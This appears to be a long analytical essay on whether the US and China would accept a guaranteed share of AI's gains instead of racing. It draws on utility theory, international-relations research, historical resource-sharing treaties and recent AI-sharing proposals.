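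The later data support only part of this account. Defeat in a crisis or a war raised the risk of an irregular exit, but not of a regular one. Victory helped leaders surprisingly little, slightly lowering the risk of an irregular exit after a crisis but having no clear effect on that risk after a war. Leaders were less likely to lose office if they started a conflict, but not if their country was attacked. Goemans suggests that starting a war gives a leader a chance to deal with rivals at home, as Idi Amin apparently tried to do when Uganda invaded Tanzania in 1978 during a revolt in its own army. But leaders choose which conflicts to start, so these patterns may not be causal.

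Chiozza and Goemans (2011) develop the argument into a theory of why wars begin. Leaders who expect to leave office peacefully have little to gain from a conflict and much to lose, while the reverse is true for those who expect to be removed violently. Debs and Goemans apply the same logic to bargaining in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*. In their model, leaders concede more when the outcome has less effect on their hold on power and when losing power is less dangerous.

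Promising a leader a safe retirement can therefore make a settlement more attractive. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) recommends giving despots an easy way out, and reports that 23% of the rulers deposed in Africa since the end of the Cold War went into exile, about 8% went to prison and 5% died violently. Such promises don't always work. Daniel Krcmaric contrasts Amin, who fled in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia, with Muammar Gaddafi, who fought to the death in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary. Some commentators thought Gaddafi feared an international trial. If so, he may have doubted that any host could protect him for long.

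An AI race would give leaders some of these incentives but not others. Building data centres wouldn't give a leader a way to send disloyal officers to the front. The race might also outlast the leader's time in office. An American president, who can win only two elections, might leave before anyone knew the result. The greater danger is a leader whose supporters would see any compromise as a betrayal, because that leader might reject a share that nearly everyone in the country would be better off accepting.

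### Risks taken to avoid a loss

Leaders might also gamble when their own jobs are safe. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, explains why people in the disease problem described earlier took more risks to avoid losses than to obtain gains. According to the theory, people judge gains and losses from a starting point, called the reference point, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the size of these effects from the choices of 25 graduate students. In their estimates, a gain of x had a value of x^0.88, and a loss of x had a value of −2.25 × x^0.88.

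If a government followed these formulas, the share it needed at even odds would depend on its reference point:

| What the government compares outcomes with | Share it needs in order not to race |
|---|---|
| Its present 10 units | 45% |
| An even split of 5,000 units | 38% |
| Winning all 10,000 units | 55% |

These figures leave out the theory's claim that people give probabilities the wrong weight. Two governments that both expected to win would together need 109% of the total to accept a split, so they would race. Two governments that compared an even split with their present holdings would both accept it. Once a government thought of 5,000 units as its own, it would break the agreement only if its chance of winning everything were above 69%, compared with 50% for a government with linear utility. Negotiators would therefore want to reach an agreement before either side began to expect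 victory.

Case studies of crises offer some support for prospect theory. Rose McDermott's work on the Iranian hostage crisis is a well-known example. In April 1980, President Carter approved a dangerous mission to rescue American hostages in Tehran, over his secretary of state's objections. The mission failed and eight servicemen died. McDermott argues that Carter compared his position with the time before the crisis, when the hostages were free and he was more popular, and took a large risk to regain what he had lost.

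Gambling for resurrection would also explain the decision, because Carter seemed likely to lose the coming election. He may also have thought the mission was more likely to succeed than further diplomacy. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what odds Carter believed he faced and how he valued each outcome, and documents rarely record either. The political scientist Jack Levy has warned that researchers can easily choose a reference point after the fact to fit what a leader did. They also tend to study dramatic gambles, although the theory makes predictions about leaders who quietly accepted losses too.

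Crisis studies can show that a leader talked about losses and then took a risk, but they can't measure how much the talk of losses contributed. The laboratory evidence for the effect is much better, though it comes from people deciding alone over small sums. One of Levy's observations still matters for an AI agreement. After one state takes something from another, the winner soon regards it as its own, while the loser still regards it as stolen. Both then see any compromise as a loss, and both may take risks to avoid it.

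### Whether states care about the gap

Political scientists also disagree about what states want. Neoliberal institutionalists assume that states mainly want absolute gains, meaning more than they have now, and expect a good deal of cooperation. Structural realists assume that states mainly want relative gains, meaning more than their rivals get, and expect more conflict.

Joseph Grieco argued the realist side in 1988, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. Because no authority stands above states, he wrote, each must worry that a partner who gains more from cooperation will later use the difference against it. This is a problem even if the partner never cheats. Grieco represented a state's utility as:

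U = V − k × (W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If China's k were one third and each country now had 10 units, China would reject a deal that gave it 2,000 and the United States 8,000, even though the deal would make China 200 times as rich.

This formula is linear, like the security payoff in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, so caring about the gap would not make China more willing to race. At even odds, China would still need about 5,000 units to stay out, whatever the value of k. A concern with relative gains favors racing only if being first has a special value that a tie lacks, as with the positional goods discussed earlier.

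Powell showed in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states could behave as Grieco describes even if they cared only about their own gains. In Powell's model, this behavior depends on the threat of force. If the losses from war would be small enough to make it a real option, a state that gains less than its rival may later lose what it has gained, so it has reason to refuse a deal that gives its rival more. The same state can accept any deal that makes it better off if the losses would be too large for war to be worth fighting.

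For example, suppose that after the 8,000–2,000 split, either country can start a war, and the odds of winning depend on the square of each side's resources. The United States would then win 94% of the time. If it has linear utility, it will attack unless war would destroy more than about 15% of the total. If war would destroy only 10%, China would end up with about 530 units on average instead of 2,000, so the deal is worth much less to China than it appears. If war would destroy 20%, China can keep all 2,000 and has no reason to mind that the United States has more.

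How much China should worry also depends on the American utility curve. If the United States had logarithmic utility and would be left with 1 unit after a defeat, it would not risk its 8,000 units on a 94% chance of taking the rest, even if the war destroyed nothing. A state with concave utility may therefore be sensitive to gaps because it suspects that its rival's utility is linear.

This makes it risky to infer a utility curve from the deals that a state refuses. On Powell's account, better defences or a more reliable guarantee could lead China to accept the 8,000–2,000 split without changing its preferences. An analyst who saw only the refusal might wrongly conclude that China valued rank for its own sake and that no increase in wealth would satisfy it. Powell's and Grieco's accounts are closer than they look, because Grieco also expected k to be higher between adversaries than between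 allies. But if k represents fear of attack, a model that already includes the risk of betrayal should omit k to avoid counting the same fear twice.

When two sides divide a fixed total, the distinction between absolute and relative gains matters little. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of a dispute in which China kept what it already held and India got less than it wanted. Whatever goodwill followed, each side went without what the other kept. Each country in an AI agreement could compare its share with its present 10 units and see an enormous absolute gain, or compare it with its rival's share and see that every extra unit came at the rival's expense.

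### Land that nobody had mapped or could use

A division also has to last. Powell (1996) argued that the probability of war depends on how far the division of benefits differs from the division of power. If the two roughly match, neither side can gain enough by force to outweigh its losses from fighting. Agreements over new territory and technology provide a rough test of this idea and of the idea that states share more readily when they don't know who will win.

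The oldest of these agreements was the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, in which Portugal and Castile drew a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal could claim newly found lands east of the line, and Castile could claim those west of it. The two rivals knew very little about what they were dividing. Columbus had returned from the Caribbean only the year before, believing that he had reached Asia, and nobody could measure longitude well enough to say where the line ran. Neither crown consulted the people who already lived in most of these lands.

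Neither Portugal nor Castile was clearly ahead. Portugal had more experience of ocean navigation and had rounded the southern tip of Africa in 1488, while Castile was larger and had Columbus's discoveries. They had also fought a war in the 1470s, so they knew how much harm another would do.

Spain and Portugal kept to the agreement fairly well, with adjustments. When both claimed the Moluccas, the spice islands on the far side of the world, Charles V of Spain gave up his claim in 1529 for 350,000 ducats. Portuguese settlers in Brazil later moved far beyond the line, and after several border conflicts the two governments abandoned it in the Treaty of Madrid of 1750. France, England and the Netherlands, which had received nothing, ignored the division as soon as they had the ships to do so. Powell's argument fits both the general compliance of Spain and Portugal and the refusal of the excluded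 states to respect the division.

When they agreed to the Treaty of Tordesillas, Portugal mainly wanted to protect its route around Africa, and Castile wanted to explore westward. Both could have gained from the dividing line even if their utility had been linear, though the treaty also looks like two cautious powers insuring each other. It is therefore good evidence that rivals can divide something of unknown value, but weak evidence about why they do it.

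The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 dealt with uncertainty by leaving Antarctica undivided. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union, the countries most capable of operating there, made no claims and recognised none, but reserved the right to make them later. The treaty left these positions as they were, prohibited new claims and military bases, and allowed each of the main parties to inspect the others' stations at any time.

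The arrangement has lasted for more than sixty years. No party has asked for the 30-year review. Governments negotiated rules for mining in 1988, but France and Australia refused to go ahead with them, and in 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining. Any of the main parties can ask for a review of the ban from 2048.

Countries have given up little by keeping the Antarctic treaty, because nobody has found a way to mine profitably under thick ice so far from any market. A country that tried would also find it hard to hide the work. Countries would give up much more by pausing AI development, because the technology is already valuable. Antarctica is a closer precedent for leaving distant resources, perhaps those in space, alone until someone can use them.

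### When one country already has the lead

In the negotiations over the deep seabed, the United States had to decide whether to share resources that it was in a strong position to mine. Parts of the ocean floor beyond any country's waters hold lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In the 1960s, some experts expected these to be enormously valuable, and American companies were among the leaders in technology for collecting them. In 1970 President Nixon proposed that countries give up their claims to the deep seabed and pay substantial royalties from mining, mostly to benefit poorer countries.

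The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments completed in 1982, set up an international authority to license seabed mining and an international company to do some of it. Each applicant had to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and the authority would keep one for its own company or for developing countries. This is a clever way to divide something of unknown value, because an applicant who doesn't know which site it will get has no reason to make one worse than the other. But the convention also limited production and required mining companies to sell their technology to the authority's company. President Reagan refused to sign it, objecting to these terms and to how little control the United States would have over decisions.

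The refusal is roughly what the earlier calculations predict for a likely winner. In Forethought's model, a country with logarithmic utility and a 90% chance of winning wants about 40% of the total, while one with even odds will settle for 1%. The change since 1970 also fits Forethought's claim that a leader grows less generous as its lead becomes clearer. Politics is at least as good an explanation, though. Reagan distrusted international economic planning far more than Nixon did, and he might have rejected the same terms even without a lead.

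By the early 1990s, metal prices had fallen and commercial mining looked decades away. The convention was about to take effect without most of the industrial countries, which would have had to provide much of the money. In 1994, governments dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined. The poorer countries gave up most of what they had won in 1982 to bring the industrial countries in. The United States signed the revised terms, but the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, never approved them.

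The division has not yet had a serious test, since no company had begun commercial mining in the area by 2025. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American law, including in international waters. Demand for battery metals had made the seabed look valuable again, and the United States, which had never accepted the division, had little reason to wait for the authority's permission.

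The United States shared satellite communications technology that it could have kept to itself. Intelsat, an international organisation, built and owned the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but committed to a joint system without substantial pressure from other countries. Under the interim agreements of 1964, members invested capital and received financial returns, satellite service and free access to technical information. Each country's voting share depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from its international telephone traffic.

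The United States, the leader, kept control at first. It began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5%, so the United States couldn't make them without at least one European country. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans couldn't block those decisions forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

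In return for quick agreement on these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the US share of the votes to 40% and moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself. Forethought warned that a temporary deal between rivals would favour whichever side had grown stronger by the time of the review. With Intelsat, the United States, as the leader, expected its terms to get worse and accepted this in advance. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for over a decade. It became a private company in 2001, after competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had reduced its value to rich members.

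The United States was already ahead in communications satellites, so fear of losing a race for the technology was not its reason for sharing. It was behind the Soviet Union in the rest of the space race and wanted a quick success that would also impress developing countries. Imposing its own system on them would have spoiled the effect. It also needed other countries' consent to put ground stations on their territory. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they couldn't, and settled for the best terms they could get.

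The Soviet Union, the main rival, was not a member of Intelsat and launched its own small system in 1971. Intelsat is evidence that a leader will share with allies to gain an advantage over a rival. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a similar AI project, in which the United States would run daily affairs and other members would have real influence over a few decisions. That might make the leading coalition stronger and more legitimate, but it wouldn't give China a reason to stop racing.

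### Small stakes and chosen cases

These agreements are weak evidence about the shape of a government's utility curve because the stakes were too small. The American company that managed Intelsat raised $200 million in its first share sale, about 0.03% of American output in 1964. As in the laboratory contests, curvature hardly matters at this scale. A government with linear utility would want a guaranteed 50% of the prize to give up an even chance of becoming 1% richer, and one with a gamma of 2 would want 49.8%. Governments that shared satellites or seabed minerals must therefore have had other reasons, such as the damage from conflict or the need for each other's cooperation.

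The Americas turned out to be worth far more than 1% of Spain's or Portugal's wealth, but nobody knew that in 1494, and neither crown risked its survival by signing the Treaty of Tordesillas. A government that agreed to share the gains from AI might lose its independence if the agreement failed.

The cases are also limited to ones in which governments reached an agreement. None of the leading space powers joined the Moon Agreement of 1979, which declared the moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. In 1946, the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed in the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. It would give up its bombs only once controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The stakes in those talks were much closer to those of an AI race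 than the stakes in Antarctica were, though we can't tell from one failure how often such talks would succeed.

Parties to the successful agreements also had ways to protect themselves that might not work for AI. Antarctic stations are easy to inspect. A company that mines the seabed needs a legal title that other countries and its lenders will respect, so it benefits from an international licence. Intelsat's members could refuse to provide ground stations. A government that broke one of these agreements could have gained a mine or a telephone network, but not the power to stop the others from responding.

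## What governments and AI companies say and do about sharing

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the other a guaranteed share of the wealth from advanced AI. Both are investing heavily to lead, and since September 2026 they have agreed to discuss the risks. A government could behave this way under very different utility curves.

### How the two governments have acted

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, aimed to cut regulation, speed up data centre construction and sell complete packages of American AI to allies, while keeping the most advanced chips from rivals. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) report in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that Trump officials saw wider access to American AI as a way to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets.

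On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also expected winning to help address the technology's risks. If he meant that the winner takes everything, we can't infer the shape of his utility curve from his remark, because the shape makes no difference in a winner-take-all race.

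Trump might want everything the winner gets, or he might mainly fear losing. In IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026), the commentator Bill O'Reilly says Trump believes that China would use AI as a weapon and "dominate the world". This is only O'Reilly's interpretation. A leader with this fear could have sharply concave utility and still race to avoid losing.

Twelve days after Trump's remarks, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical apart from the name. Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a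 channel for reporting incidents.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But the United States had tightened its restrictions on technology exports to China days before the meeting, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

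These agreements could reduce dangers to both countries, which would benefit governments with linear utility as well as cautious ones. A hotline also requires a government to give up very little, so agreeing to one doesn't show that the government would give up a chance of winning 10,000 units for a guaranteed 5,000.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's action plan for global AI governance, published at the same time, called for helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Neither proposal offered to halt China's own AI development. In 2024, the Chinese government set up a 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) fund for the chip industry, and in early 2025 the technology company Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan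 on cloud computing and AI over three years.

A country that is behind has a reason to call for sharing even if its utility is linear. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning and China has a 30% chance. If both governments have linear utility, China should welcome an even split, since racing would win it only 30% of the prize on average, and the United States should refuse because it expects 70%. So we would expect the leader to talk about winning and the laggard to talk about cooperation even if neither government had concave utility.

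### What company owners stand to gain

Some company leaders now want to slow down. In September, the day before Trump's remarks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to give safety measures time to catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. According to IBTimes UK, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and restrictions on advanced models that fail safety requirements in a November essay. These measures would constrain the companies but would not divide the winnings among them.

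An owner with linear utility could support a slower race too. Suppose slowing down cut the risk of a universally ruinous disaster from 15% to 5%, without changing any company's chance of winning if no disaster happens. The owner's stake would be worth about 12% more on average. If the owner discounts future income by 10% a year, this gain would justify a delay of up to about 14 months.

A company's legal structure also affects how much its owners gain from winning. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Its nonprofit parent was to receive anything above the cap. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company.

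The effect of the cap is easiest to see for someone who invested 1 unit. Suppose the stake would be worth 1,000 units without a cap if OpenAI won the whole market, 500 if it split the market evenly with a rival, and nothing if it lost. If winning and losing are equally likely and everyone has linear utility, the owners would compare the options as follows:

| Owner | OpenAI wins | Even split | OpenAI loses | Better option |
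|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with a capped stake | 100 | 100 | 0 | Splitting |
| Nonprofit entitled to the excess | 900 | 400 | 0 | Racing |
| Investor with ordinary shares | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | No difference |

The cap made investors with linear utility behave as if their utility were bounded. A capped investor would have accepted a guaranteed 5% of the market instead of racing, while one with ordinary shares would have wanted 50%. But the cap also gave the nonprofit a financial reason to race, since racing would have brought it 450 units on average and splitting only 400. The nonprofit might still have preferred to split, because its mission to benefit humanity would have required it to consider the harm a race could do.

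High valuations don't show that owners want their own company to beat the others. A share price depends on what investors expect on average, and an investor with shares in several AI companies may not care which of them wins. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. But he also notes that a few people hold controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta. Such owners have far more to gain from their own company winning than investors with shares in several companies do.

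### Proposals to share the technology

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that both countries obtain the most powerful AI at the same time. Goldstein and Salib think disarmament would be harder to achieve for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because a country that gave up advanced AI would also give up new medicines and enormous wealth. Sharing is easier, since the leading country can give the other a copy of its model and still use it. But the leading country might secretly keep a better model for itself.

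To prevent this, the two governments would merge a leading laboratory from each country and give the merged laboratory enough money, chips and talent to stay ahead of every other developer. The laboratory would adapt each new model to each country's political context and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because the best model is little use to a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival.

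Goldstein and Salib write that the only drawback of peace is "giving up a shot at ruling the world". They assume that rising from equality to dominance is worth much less than avoiding defeat. With logarithmic utility, going from 5,000 units of resources to 10,000 adds 0.3 to utility, while falling to 1 unit subtracts 3.7. With linear utility, the gain and the loss are almost equal, so a government that thought it was ahead would reject the joint laboratory unless racing was dangerous enough.

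The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a more detailed plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the group recommends a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance gradually instead of racing in secret.

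Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the plan would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones, of which the project thinks they could find 98.5%. They would move the chips to data centres that both could inspect, and raise a limit on AI capabilities at the same rate in both countries. Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth.

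The project thinks China would agree partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. That reason applies to any side that is behind, even one with linear utility. The United States has more to give up, and the scenario simply assumes that its leaders are wise and foresighted. If the United States has a 70% chance of winning when there is no disaster, then with linear utility it should accept an even split only if the risk of disaster is above 29%. With logarithmic utility, it should accept even if racing is perfectly safe.

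Astral Codex Ten also argues that powerful AI would create "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". Its examples are people who want faster growth or earlier cures, and who could get both even if AI development slowed down. A government that wants to be first is harder to satisfy. In the scenario, abundance wouldn't make the United States and China safe from each other. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would grow about ninefold in a decade. The two governments would therefore agree to confine AI-driven growth to special zones that both could monitor.

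The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal because it has no actual decision procedures. If the two governments don't know who would settle disputes about the rules, they will find it hard to estimate what the agreement is worth to them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a 95% chance of a great future if the plan lasts ten years and governments carry it out well. A government deciding whether to sign would also have to consider the chance that the governments carry it out badly.

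### Proposals to share the income

Bostrom suggests that a rival could own part of the leading AI company. People and governments anywhere could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and the host government would promise not to seize the company. He acknowledges that shared ownership may seem unnecessary if AI produces astronomical wealth, since even 10 solar systems would satisfy most personal wants that don't depend on rank. But some people care about rank, and others may be more reassured by owning shares than by a prediction of abundance.

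Suppose China owned 20% of an American company that would win all 10,000 units if China stayed out of the race. China would get 2,000 units by staying out. It could also race without giving up its shares, which would make losing less painful. It would then get 2,000 units if it lost and 10,000 if it won. So if racing were free and safe, China would be better off racing, whatever its utility curve.

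The shares could still keep China out of the race if racing were dangerous. Suppose joining would give China an even chance of winning but add a risk of a disaster that left both countries with 1 unit. China should stay out if the added risk is above about 10% under logarithmic utility, but only if it is above 67% under linear utility. Bostrom concedes that rivals would not abandon their projects now, but thinks they might if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

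Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, in which the United States would hold 52% of the equity and eight other founding members would share 15%. Governments and companies could buy another 23%. The last 10% would go only to countries that agree to stop training frontier models, with half divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. These countries would also get cheap access to AI and a promise that the project's members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

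If every country qualified, China's free share would be about 0.9%, mostly because it has about 17% of the world's population. If the whole project is worth 10,000 units, China would get about 90 units and the United States 5,200. Each should prefer its share to racing if its chance of winning is below the following levels:

| Utility curve | China, offered 90 units | United States, offered 5,200 units |
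|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9% | 52% |
| Square root | 9% | 72% |
| Logarithmic | 49% | 93% |
| Gamma 2 | 99% | 99.99% |

If China has logarithmic utility, it should therefore accept this small share unless it is almost as likely to win as the United States. These figures exclude the other benefits of good standing, and the promise to respect sovereignty may be worth more to China than the money. China could also buy more shares, which would raise its limit.

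The United States might join for reasons that don't depend on its utility curve. Forethought expects the project to share costs, attract foreign talent and secure the supply of chips, making success more likely. The United States could also decide most questions with its 52% of the votes, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

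Many other proposals would share AI's benefits with countries that have no realistic chance of winning the AI race. Dennis and colleagues describe three motives for this: helping poorer countries grow, giving them more control over the technology they use, and advancing the sharer's own foreign policy. The first motive also relies on concave utility, but it doesn't depend on anyone facing risk. If people have logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth 50 times as much to someone with a fiftieth of the income.

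They also distinguish sharing money from sharing access to AI systems or the resources to build them. Money would raise a recipient's income without directly helping it develop AI. Chips and technical knowledge would make the recipient less dependent on the sharer, but could also spread dangerous capabilities or intensify competition. The sharer might use either kind of benefit to coerce the recipient, and the recipient would then have reason to value a promised share less.

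### Why racing doesn't reveal a utility curve

A government with linear utility may race because no rival will offer it enough to stop. A government with concave utility will also race if it expects its rival to break the agreement and the condition worked out earlier for insecure shares holds. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, said in the Bloomberg article on the Shenzhen summit, republished by The Straits Times, that the meeting would not change America's decision to compete strategically with China. If Chinese leaders share his view, they may doubt that any American promise would last.

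A government might also expect only modest gains from AI. Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to believe that AI will matter about as much as electricity than to expect it to improve explosively. Leaders who compare AI to electricity would see the race as ordinary economic competition. The shape of the utility curve hardly affects their choices when the gains are modest, as in the earlier example where the winner gets 11 units and the loser keeps 9.

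A government that would accept 1% of the prize can still only race or stay out if nobody has offered it a share, so its choice to race doesn't show whether its utility is concave or linear. How hard it races doesn't show this either if the loser can't keep its savings, as in Forethought's example.

Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to have linear or logarithmic utility. If both types would certainly race when they have no offer, then by Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the observer should still think the two types equally likely after seeing the government race.

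If a rival offered half the prize with reliable enforcement, a government with linear utility that thinks it is ahead might refuse 95% of the time. One with logarithmic utility might still refuse 20% of the time, perhaps because of domestic politics. An observer who started with a 50% probability that the government has linear utility would then raise it to 83% after a refusal and lower it to 6% after an acceptance. These percentages are invented to illustrate that an observer can learn about a government's utility function only from situations in which the two types would behave differently.

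Even then, the observer may learn more about a country's leader than about the country. In a September survey of 2,140 American adults, reported by IBTimes UK, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. This suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for winning is a poor guide to what most Americans want, though someone can dislike the pace of AI without being willing to share with China.

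### What would tell the explanations apart

The price a government asks for restraint would be more informative than its speeches, especially if the price changed when forecasts of AI's benefits changed. For a government with a 70% chance of winning, the smallest acceptable guaranteed amount would be:

| Utility curve | Prize of 10,000 units | Prize of 1,000,000 units | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
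| Linear | 7,000 | 700,000 | 100-fold |
| Square root | 4,942 | 490,420 | 99-fold |
| Logarithmic | 631 | 15,849 | 25-fold |
| Gamma 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Almost none |

If a government's forecasts rose and it kept asking for the same percentage, its gamma would probably be well below 1. If it asked for a much smaller percentage, its gamma would probably be 1 or more. An observer would have to check that the government's estimate of its chances hadn't changed at the same time.

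The bargaining results showed that governments have a reason to exaggerate how large a share they need to agree, so negotiators could offer a choice between a larger share and stronger safeguards. At even odds, a government with linear utility would usually choose the larger share, while one with logarithmic utility would gain more from better enforcement. A government that wanted to hide its caution could still choose the larger share, but it would then get a less reliable agreement.

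Inspections would help show whether a government refuses to share because it distrusts its rival. If it refused half the prize when enforcement was weak but accepted the same offer once it could inspect its rival's data centres, distrust would explain the earlier refusal better than linear utility. If it still refused once it could inspect them, but accepted after new evidence that AI would produce far more wealth, it had probably doubted the size of the gains.

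Buying shares in a rival's AI companies would also be evidence of concave utility, because the shares pay out when the rival wins. A government with concave utility should be willing to pay more for this insurance than the shares return on average, even if it distrusts treaties. Failing to buy them would be weak evidence against concave utility, because the United States can block foreign investments on security grounds, and a victorious rival might confiscate the shares just when the government needed them.

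A desire to dominate might explain why a government refuses a deal when concern for resources can't. A government with linear utility and a 70% chance of winning should accept a guaranteed 75% of the prize. If it refuses 75% and then 90%, even though its odds haven't changed and it trusts that the deal will be enforced, it probably wants to be first for its own sake.
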